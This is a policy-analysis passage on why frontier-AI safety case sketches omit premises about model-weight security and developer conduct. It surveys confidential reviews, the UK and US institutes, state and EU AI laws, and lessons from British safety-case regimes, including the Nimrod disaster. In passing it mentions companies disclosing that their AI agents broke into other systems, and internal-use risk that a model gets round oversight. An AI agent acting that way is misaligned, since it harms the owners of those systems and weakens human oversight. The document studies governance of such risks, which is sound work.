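An attacker could use a full penetration test report to find weaknesses, so a developer may have detailed evidence for a security claim and good reason not to publish it. Secrecy therefore differs from the tractability explanation, because the method and the results both exist. Commercial incentive is not the only reason for secrecy, since the public would also suffer if somebody stole the model.

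TIME reports that the consultancy Gladstone AI circulated an unredacted version of its 2025 data centre study inside the White House and published a redacted one. Readers of the public version learn that Gladstone believes top data centres are vulnerable, but they can't check some of the most important details.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that attackers could target the assurance infrastructure, meaning the systems that produce and hold the evidence for a safety case. They also note that companies building products on frontier models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers do not currently make these available.

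Developers can also use secrecy as an excuse. A redaction may protect a network diagram or spare the company embarrassment, and readers can't tell which. A developer could probably publish four things without helping a competent attacker: the security level it claims to have reached, the date of the last outside test, the kinds of attacker the testers imitated, and how long serious findings stayed open. A low rating might encourage some attackers, but Anthropic has already admitted publicly that its defences are insufficient against advanced state hackers. A developer that withholds even these facts needs a better reason than the danger of detailed disclosure.

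Secrecy cannot explain much of why the sketches omit security premises, because an imaginary developer has no network to protect. Clymer and colleagues invented a red team and what it was paid. They could also have invented an outside assessment of how well the developer secures its model weights, and left the details confidential.

### Confidential review with a public verdict

For real models, an obvious remedy is to show the evidence to a trusted reviewer, who then publishes a conclusion. AI developers have tried this for other claims. Anthropic (2025) redacted some text from its pilot sabotage report and published METR's review with it. For the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted version and published two reviews, with an appendix on its process and how the reviews differed.

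A reviewer's approval tells an outsider more if the reviewer would probably have rejected an insecure developer. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of secure developers and 30% of insecure ones. A reader who initially thought a developer was 50% likely to be secure should raise that to 75% after an approval. If the reviewer approved 80% of insecure developers, the reader should raise it only to about 53%. A reviewer's past refusals therefore make its approvals more informative. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR published this verdict even though it depends on Anthropic for access, which is some evidence that it does not approve everything.

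The reader also needs to know that the developer could not have suppressed a bad verdict. If a company can commission three reviews and publish the best one, an approval is weak evidence of good security. The developer and the reviewers should therefore agree on publication before the review starts, and the reviewers should state in the verdict which systems they saw, for how long, and which attackers they considered.

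Redaction can also affect the review. In November 2026 METR published an investigation, based on unusually deep access, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted". Outsiders can still learn from the conclusion, but they have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check the reasoning for mistakes. A second reviewer with the same access would help more than a longer public summary.

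None of these METR reviews was mainly about weight security, and reviewing that would need specialists in breaking into networks. Those reviewers would also become a security risk. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts on secure outside access to frontier models and set out the risks each kind of access creates. The security risk would be greater under Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal for permanent outside evaluators with access like an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. These evaluators would need the same vetting and two-person rules as the staff they were checking.

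### Missing evidence and unfavourable evidence

Missing evidence explains the omission of security premises less well than the omission of premises about company conduct. Nobody had a tested way to measure whether a company would give up revenue after a warning. For theft, however, RAND had published its security scale before the sketch writers needed it, and companies could already buy penetration tests and access audits. Goemans and colleagues had cited the RAND report, so the sketch writers' specialism is a better explanation than a lack of methods for why they left out theft.

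The tractability explanation does hold for undetected theft and state attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls securing weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security, and no amount of testing could confirm that a developer had succeeded. The explanation holds partly for containment. Developers can now run very large tests with capable agents, which was not possible with the models available when the 2024 sketches were written, but a clean result still doesn't show that a more capable model would be contained. An author could address all these limits by naming the attackers that the premise covers and leaving the rest as an open defeater.

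In a safety case for a current model, the larger difficulty is that some of the evidence is unfavourable. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below level 3, the security premise would fail in any case that needs protection against advanced state hackers, and better assessment methods would only confirm this. To satisfy it, the developers would need to isolate their systems, tighten their supply chains and restrict what employees can see, all of which Rosen expects to slow development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

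## Who is charged with asking: institutes' remits and AI laws

When the six sketches appeared, no AI law in force in Britain, the European Union or the United States required developers to show that their weights were secure or that they would keep their commitments. Government institutes could ask for such evidence, but developers were free to refuse. According to the mandate explanation, this is why the sketches contain no argument for either premise.

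### How a remit can remove a premise

Institutes study what they are allowed to test. If a developer gives an institute access to a model for three weeks, the institute's staff learn a lot about the model but almost nothing about how the developer would decide to withdraw one, and they write about what they know. Developers tend to answer the questions they are asked, so a questionnaire about hacking and biological weapons will lead them to report on those topics.

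A premise can also go unchecked when it concerns two authorities. Suppose an AI institute tests models and a cybersecurity agency advises companies on their networks. The claim that nobody will steal the weights matters to an AI safety case, but the evidence for it concerns networks, so each body could reasonably leave the checking to the other.

Dividing the argument between two documents can also leave a premise out. Buhl and colleagues at AISI describe safety frameworks as setting policy for the whole organisation, while safety cases add analysis of a particular system. Under that division, the promise to withdraw a dangerous model belongs in the framework and the test results in the safety case. The claim that the developer will keep its promise for this model has no obvious place in either.

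Nobody needs a mandate to write a safety case sketch, because the author can invent both the company and its evidence. A missing mandate can keep an author from seeing a real company's records, but it can affect a sketch only indirectly, by influencing which subjects employers pay people to study.

### What the UK institute may do

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI systems, do safety research and help companies, governments and the public share information. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is "not a regulator", takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not aim to designate any system as safe. The last limit matters most here, because a safety case concludes that a system is safe enough. The institute could help develop such arguments, but its remit did not include accepting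 or rejecting real ones.

Security was in the institute's remit from the start. The founding paper lists "the adequacy of cybersecurity measures" among the things to evaluate, and mentions insecure model weights as one way determined people could misuse AI. The four evaluation areas are dangerous capabilities, effects on society, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. Company governance is not among them, and the closest the paper comes is a suggestion that researchers might develop ways to verify compliance with regulations.

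In February 2025 ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Their statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), presents the new name as a better description of what the team had always done, and lists risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. "Security" here mainly meant protecting the country from misuse of AI rather than protecting a developer's model weights from theft. The statement also calls the National Cyber Security Centre the UK's technical authority for cyber security, "including AI". Each body could therefore leave a claim about weight security to the other, though ministers expected the two to work together.

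Later changes moved the institute within government but gave it no power over developers. In October 2025 a peer asked whether it would gain binding regulatory functions. The minister stressed its commitment to research and said existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of AI risks, and says it also develops and tests mitigations. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it works with companies to "assess model safeguards and suggest mitigations",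 as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. These descriptions don't rule out studying a company's governance, but the work they describe is mostly on models.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the institute criticised AISI for relying on voluntary cooperation and being disconnected from regulatory action. In August 2026 Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Compulsory access to models would not by itself reveal how a company makes decisions, but a regulator with the power to set release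 conditions could require evidence about the company as one of them.

### What the US centre may do

The US institute has changed its name twice. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in September 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties changed less than its name. The first items on the list that the US Department of Commerce published in 2025 are nearly the same as those in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (NIST is the standards agency that houses the centre.)

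The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. This wording leaves little room for organisational claims, because testing a model cannot show that its developer would be slow to withdraw it. The centre's listed tasks don't include company governance. Security fits better, because the centre also develops guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems.

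CAISI has no power to make developers answer its questions. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government have any legal duty to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its funding is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

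An executive order of June 2026 gave the national security agencies a larger role, but again on questions about models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold, and participating developers are then asked to give the government early access. The NSA presumably knows a great deal about how states steal secrets, but in this process it measures what models can do, not how well companies protect them.

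In autumn 2026, federal bodies began to address how developers run themselves, after several companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other systems. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. It creates no legal duty, and the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

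On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) lists drills, reporting channels and outside auditors among them, and says that training should start or resume only when the company's leaders are satisfied. CAISSI helped write this guidance with much the same duties as it had in 2025, so its remit probably allowed such work all along and the subject had probably come to seem more urgent.

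### Remit or staffing at AISI

Staffing also seems a better explanation than remit for AISI's focus on models. As described earlier, AISI announced in 2024 that it expected safety cases to include evidence about a company's organisation. It would hardly have done so if its staff had thought that company organisation was outside their remit. In the same announcement, AISI said that it would first hire machine learning research scientists to work on the sketches, and would also build up its capacity in other "sociotechnical aspects".

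AISI staff wrote or co-wrote two sketches published in November 2024, before the change of name in February 2025, and two published in May 2025, after it. If the remit determined the content, the later pair should say more about security and less about organisations. But the 2025 misuse case states its organisational claims more explicitly than either 2024 paper, and the 2025 debate sketch, which AISI staff wrote alone, leaves out malicious code and escape. Four papers are not much evidence, though, and work on the later two may have started before the renaming.

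Remit and staffing are hard to separate completely, because a government that wants models tested will recruit people who can test them. But if staffing is the cause, AISI could write a sketch about developers' conduct after hiring a few auditors or organisational researchers, whereas if remit is the cause, ministers would first have to change its instructions. The evidence so far points to staffing. That is closer to the weaker form of the tractability explanation, in which authors work on the gaps their own research can fill.

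AISI's limited powers matter more once a sketch becomes a real safety case, because its staff can describe the ideal evidence about a developer's response times but cannot order the developer to produce it.

### Describing a practice and arguing that it works

AI laws give authorities power over developers, but they differ in what they require. A law can make a developer describe a practice, follow it, or argue that it works.

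Suppose a developer's framework states that only 40 employees can access the model weights. This statement describes a practice, and an auditor who finds exactly 40 names in the access logs has shown that the developer follows it. Neither the statement nor the audit establishes whether a criminal group that took over one of those accounts could copy the weights. To establish that, the developer would need an argument that specifies the attacker, explains what would stop it, and cites tests that the defences could have failed.

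The same applies to organisational claims. A framework can describe a committee that reviews warnings within a month, and the minutes can show that it met on time, but the committee might still vote every time to keep the product on sale. Claim C2.1 in the misuse case is that developers will correct a deployment within a month of seeing risk rise. To support it, the developer would have to explain why the committee would vote against the company's commercial interest.

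A safety case needs the argument. A description alone is token evidence.

### California: ten practices to describe

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that "describes how" it approaches ten matters. Three of them match premises that the sketches leave out:

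- cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from theft or modification by insiders and outsiders
- internal governance practices "to ensure implementation of these processes"
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight

A developer with weak governance could satisfy the second item by describing that governance accurately, because the item appears in a list of things to describe, even though it uses the word "ensure". The duty to comply with the framework is stronger because it turns the developer's promises into legal obligations, but the developer does not have to show in advance that it will keep them.

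The reports that accompany new models come closer to an argument. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the "other steps taken" to fulfil its framework for that model. The last item connects the developer's conduct to a particular model, which the sketches rarely do. However, it covers steps taken by the release date, whereas C2.1 concerns what the developer will do afterwards.

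Risk assessments of internal use stay confidential; according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments removed them from public disclosure. The developer sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The Act requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents, but mainly sets rules for receiving and protecting the internal-use summaries. An official could therefore receive a summary with an obvious gap and have no specific duty to ask about it.

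The reporting rules also count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign state stole a model's weights and nobody had been hurt yet, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under that heading. The absence of reported thefts is therefore even weaker evidence that weights are secure.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity, but they must explain the type of redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, which at least lets a later investigator check whether a redaction was justified.

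### New York: the same list in more detail

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027 and covers the same ten matters. It requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording should make vague statements harder to defend, but it still only requires developers to describe what they do.

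The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 went further. It required reasonable safety and cybersecurity protections and barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). A developer accused of breaking that rule would have had to argue that its protections were reasonable. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which became law in March 2026. The amendment replaced the original article. Its listed violations are failing to publish or send documents, making false statements, failing to report incidents and failing to follow the developer's own framework, but not having an inadequate framework.

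The amended Act creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than the standard three months. Large developers also need a current disclosure statement on file before they can develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The Act specifies that the statement must include names, addresses, owners and contacts. The office can require more information, so it could perhaps ask about governance later without a new law.

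### Illinois: an audit of compliance

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law's framework includes cybersecurity, internal governance and risks from internal use. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the framework and audit requirements take effect later. Audits begin in January 2028 at the earliest.

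Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must examine both whether the developer complies with the Act and its internal controls for compliance. The examination of internal controls is the closest any of the three states comes to the missing organisational premise. Internal controls are the arrangements that make people follow a policy when they would prefer not to, so an auditor's assessment of them is evidence about future as well as past conduct.

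The audit still reviews compliance rather than adequacy, so a weak framework could pass it. The law could also produce better evidence than outsiders get to see. According to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, the law requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

### The EU: adequate security and a written justification

The EU AI Act sets a stricter standard for security. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) to assess and mitigate that risk and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider with poor security would breach this duty even if it described its practices accurately. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

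The safety and security chapter of the code of practice, published in July 2025, covers internal governance, which Article 55 does not explicitly mention. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but a provider that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Signatories write a report on each model, which must justify in detail why its systemic risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. This is very close to a safety case with defeaters. They must also state which attackers, including insiders, their security measures are meant to stop, and explain how the measures stop them. For governance, they commit to assigning responsibility for risks, providing resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of a healthy culture include staff surveys and reporting channels that people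 actually use.

The code therefore requires an argument about the model and its security, but sets out governance commitments separately. A signatory could apparently justify a model's risks in one document and describe its own risk culture in another, without arguing that the justification depends on the culture. A reviewer at the Commission's AI Office could make that connection, but the code does not clearly require the signatory to.

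Legal coverage of internal use is also less certain in the EU than in California. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Under the code, signatories should consider risk throughout a model's life, but it is debatable how far the Act itself covers a model that a company uses only for its own research.

| Law | Internal governance | Weight security | Internal use | Outside check |
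|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Describe and follow | Describe and follow | Describe and follow; confidential summaries to the state | No compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Describe in detail and follow | Describe in detail and follow | As in California, but the state must agree to a different schedule | No compulsory audit; a dedicated office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Include in the framework | Include cybersecurity in the framework | Include in the framework | Annual audit of compliance and internal controls |
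| EU AI Act and code | Code: assign responsibility and promote a healthy culture | Act: ensure adequate protection; code: explain which attackers it stops | Uncertain before a model reaches the market | Commission can request information and evaluate models |

### What should change at each date

If the mandate explanation is right, developers' documents should change when the duties begin, and the changes should match what each law requires.

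| From | New duty | Prediction of the mandate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | None in force | Everyone leaves both kinds of premise unargued |
| August 2025 | EU security duty and code | Arguments about security appear in reports to the Commission, with less change in public |
| January 2026 | California's framework | Public descriptions of governance, weight security and internal use, but few arguments that they work |
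| January 2027 | New York's framework | More detailed descriptions of the same matters |
| January 2028 | Illinois's audits | Evidence on whether developers follow their frameworks, but little on whether the frameworks are adequate |

All six sketches belong in the first row, where the mandate, tractability and shared convention explanations predict the same result, so the sketches don't support the mandate explanation over the other two.

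The first row is also less clear-cut for security than for conduct. The AI Act became law in the summer of 2024, before any of the six sketches, so their authors could have known that European providers would soon need adequate cybersecurity. Authors concerned mainly with future legal duties had a reason to include weight security in 2024, but most still didn't argue for it. They had no comparable reason to include a developer's willingness to withdraw a product, because no law mentioned it. The mandate explanation therefore fits the omission of organisational premises better than the omission of security premises.

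New sketches would also be an imperfect test, because the laws bind developers, not the nonprofit and institute staff who write most of the sketches. These staff might follow the law to be useful to developers, or they might carry on as before. Developers' reports on real models are a better test, but between 2025 and 2026 audit methods also improved, models became more dangerous and several companies had embarrassing incidents. Any of these changes could have led a developer to write more about its own conduct.

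Lawmakers may also have required developers to describe their governance partly because developers had already shown they were willing to do so. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature says that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, and that the law is meant to make this reporting consistent. A governance description published in 2026 may therefore be weak evidence of the law's effect, and the first check is whether the same paragraph appears in the developer's 2024 framework.

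California's revenue threshold could allow a cleaner test of whether legal requirements or research difficulty better explains the omissions. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year must publish basic facts about the model but does not need a framework. Companies just above and below the threshold have access to the same research methods, so if only those above it described their governance and weight security, the legal requirement would be the likelier explanation. However, few companies are likely to be near the threshold, and the smaller ones may have fewer staff to write reports. Following one company as its revenue crossed $500 million, to see what it added to its reports, would be more informative.

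## What happened where regulators required organisational claims

No AI law yet requires a developer to argue, before releasing a model, that its staff will follow its procedures. British regulators have long required something similar from nuclear operators, oil companies and the armed forces. If the mandate explanation is right, these organisations' safety cases should include organisational claims, though the evidence for them may be poor.

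### Three British duties

The operator of a British nuclear site needs a licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The standard licence conditions require safety cases for every phase from design to decommissioning. Other conditions require the operator to train its staff, put suitably experienced people in charge of work that affects safety, keep enough money and people to run the site, and control any reorganisation that could make it less safe. Much of what an operator must show about itself therefore comes under conditions separate from the safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation issues the licences and gives its inspectors a guide to judging safety cases. It also approves a security plan for each site under separate regulations dating from 2003.

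The offshore duty followed the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, when an explosion and fires destroyed the North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, wanted operators to use safety cases to demonstrate safety to themselves as well as to a regulator, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. Under regulations introduced in 1992, an operator could not run an installation until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. The case had to show that the company's management system was adequate to ensure compliance with safety law, and that the company had adequate arrangements for auditing that system. The operator also had a legal duty to follow the procedures in the case. These requirements are close to the organisational claim that the AI sketches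 leave unsupported. The regulations concern major accidents and do not require a separate argument about deliberate attack.

Military aircraft have needed safety cases since September 2002. The current rule, the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205*, requires each case to have one owner at a time, who must review it at least once a year and address human factors in flying and maintenance. The authority reviews the case before an aircraft becomes active on the military register. Its manual adds that the case needs a safety management system that works in practice, not just on paper. To check this, it suggests asking when somebody last reviewed the system, what weaknesses they found and how much has been fixed. Honest answers are better evidence than a policy because they could embarrass the owner. The authority's *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2025) list separate guidance from 2021 on cyber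 security for airworthiness.

| Regime | What the operator must show about itself | Who reviews it | Where security comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Training, competence, resources and control of reorganisation, largely under separate licence conditions | Office for Nuclear Regulation | A separate security plan |
| Offshore | An adequate management system and audit arrangements, in the safety case itself | HSE at first, now a joint regulator that includes it | No separate argument about attack in the safety case |
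| Military aviation | An effective safety management system, in the safety case itself | Military Aviation Authority, since the Nimrod inquiry | Separate guidance on cyber security |

These duties have brought organisational claims into safety cases much more reliably than they have security claims. AI researchers who modelled their work on the older industries would have found little there about theft or sabotage.

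The military manual also contains an argument that writers of AI safety case sketches could use. An aircraft still in development may lack a complete safety assessment of its equipment, so the case for test flights may concentrate on the organisation, including the competence of the trials staff, tight control of the flying and the process for approving each trial. The argument relies more on the organisation when less has been proved about the aircraft, which supports the suggestion by Feakins and colleagues that organisational arguments matter more for powerful and opaque AI systems.

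Organisational claims appeared early in the military regime. The Ministry of Defence's *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) describes two safety cases for the Tornado combat aircraft, one for its release to service and one for managing its safety overall. The second, the ministry's *Tornado Safety Case* (2004), sets out the roles of the people and organisations contributing to safety, but a list of roles doesn't show that anybody performs them. The ministry was also preparing a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft in the same years.

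### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the fire, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and entered a bay where it touched a very hot air pipe. BAE Systems, which had helped write the aircraft's safety case, said that nobody would ever finally determine the cause, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

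The danger came from design decisions made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case and the ministry's Nimrod team carried out the third, while the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

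When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire risk from the hot pipe, hazard H73, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately not told the ministry how much remained unfinished. The ministry's team had given the project to a relatively junior person, failed to read BAE's reports carefully and signed off the work. The team later classed H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ also signed off, without reading any of the reports.

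The Military Aviation Authority lists errors in the finished case, four of which bear directly on the fire:

| According to the safety case | In fact |
|---|---|
| The bay had a fire detection and suppression system | It had neither |
| Crews used the hot pipe only to start the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
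| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight by 2006 |

Anyone who knew the aircraft could have corrected the first three errors by looking at it or talking to a crew. Correcting the fourth required only the maintenance records and some arithmetic. If the figure meant one leak for every million hours the fleet flew, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously all year. But the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in preparing the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

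The errors stemmed from an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The authors thought they were documenting something everybody already knew. The record was also less relevant than it looked, because much of it came from safer conditions. The permanent refuelling modification dated only from about 1989, and the RAF had flown its Nimrods harder since the late 1990s.

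### Why the duty did not produce a sound argument

The ministry was both the customer for the safety case and the authority responsible for military airworthiness, so there was no independent regulator to reject it. The ministry was also short of money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes repeated reorganisations and a target for the ministry's logistics organisation to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A 1998 airworthiness report had warned that the Nimrod force had too few people for an ageing fleet, but officials dismissed it as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The leader of the Nimrod team said he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a layer of supervision above him.

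The team had a written safety management plan, but Haddon-Cave found that the team had failed to follow it. A safety case that cited the plan as evidence of good management would therefore have made a false claim, even though the plan existed. The ministry also missed a warning in November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

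Railway safety cases had drawn complaints similar to those about military aviation, as Haddon-Cave pointed out in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry. After the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, a former railway inspector told Lord Cullen that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A compliance audit of an AI developer could go wrong in the same way. When HSE reviewed real safety cases, it found that the poor ones contained assertions in place of reasoned argument, unjustified assumptions, weak treatment of human factors and too little involvement by senior managers.

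The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority, according to his *Nimrod Review* statement (2009). But the Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) reported that people still used the term "safety case" inconsistently and that the work often still centred on equipment. Ten years of reform and a regulator with real powers had not fully shifted attention from equipment to the organisation.

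### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the method encourages the mistake made with the Nimrod. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thinks engineers should instead look for ways the system could become unsafe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she criticises regulators' use of safety cases, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's.

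The bias could also affect reviewers. A regulator who receives a well-organised argument for safety may adopt its authors' way of thinking and stop acting as an adversary. The alternative is a prescriptive regime, where the regulator specifies protective measures and checks that the developer has taken them.

Practitioners debated this on a safety engineering mailing list in 2014. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs didn't suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to both civil aviation authorities and safety case regulators. The contributor had seen no sign of systematic bias, but thought regulations could create their own biases, and gave the example of a weak rule for accepting software because it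 had worked in earlier use. That rule resembles the reasoning behind the Nimrod's "safe anyway", although it belongs to a standard with prescribed requirements.

These replies make it doubtful that safety cases are worse than the alternatives. They are much weaker evidence that safety cases are free of confirmation bias, because an assessor who shares a bias is less likely to notice it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety assurance, reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write safety cases at the end of a project, but they treat confirmation bias as a credible risk. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

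The defeaters in the AI sketches partly answer Leveson's criticism, since they require authors to write down how a claim could fail. But they offer limited protection if nobody has to answer them. The ministry signed off BAE's work even though the "open" hazards were written down.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Buhl and colleagues at GovAI acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Their opinions have some value, but many practitioners write or review safety cases for a living. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other criticisms from the literature, including poor guidance on building arguments, difficulty expressing uncertainty and dependence on the regulatory culture.

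Better evidence is hard to collect because disasters are rare. Suppose an industry would average one disaster every 20 years without safety cases and one every 40 years with them. The chance of 20 disaster-free years is then about 37% without safety cases and 61% with them, so such a record would favour the view that safety cases work by a ratio of only about 1.6 to 1. It would take about 120 disaster-free years to reach 20 to 1.

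British waters have not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. That is encouraging, but companies also redesigned their platforms after 1988, and the government moved offshore safety to a different regulator. The effect of the safety cases is hard to separate from the effect of these changes.

Researchers could count events more common than disasters, such as design changes a company made because of its safety case. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, a safety case reduces risk only when people act on its findings. By that measure, the Nimrod safety case failed before the fire, because it listed the fatal hazard and nobody removed it.

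The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites earlier work by Leveson that found management commitment to be the most important difference between organisations with high and low accident rates. If so, a safety case that omits the organisation leaves out something very important, but adding a paragraph about commitment would not make managers more committed.

### What compulsion changes

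The older regimes support the mandate explanation's main prediction. Offshore operators made claims about their own management because they had to, and the Tornado team wrote a whole safety case about its arrangements. Numerical models of organisational factors were still unproven at the time, but safety cases included organisational claims anyway, which counts against a strong version of the tractability explanation.

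A shortage of methods also does not explain the worst errors in the Nimrod case, because checking whether a bay contains a fire suppression system requires no new science. The authors had little reason to check. BAE wanted to deliver the work, the ministry's team had to find savings, and an honest answer would have meant more cost and delay for both. A duty to make a claim does not change those interests. An author who would once have left the claim out now has a reason to support it with as little effort as possible, so the duty may only replace a missing claim with one backed by token evidence.

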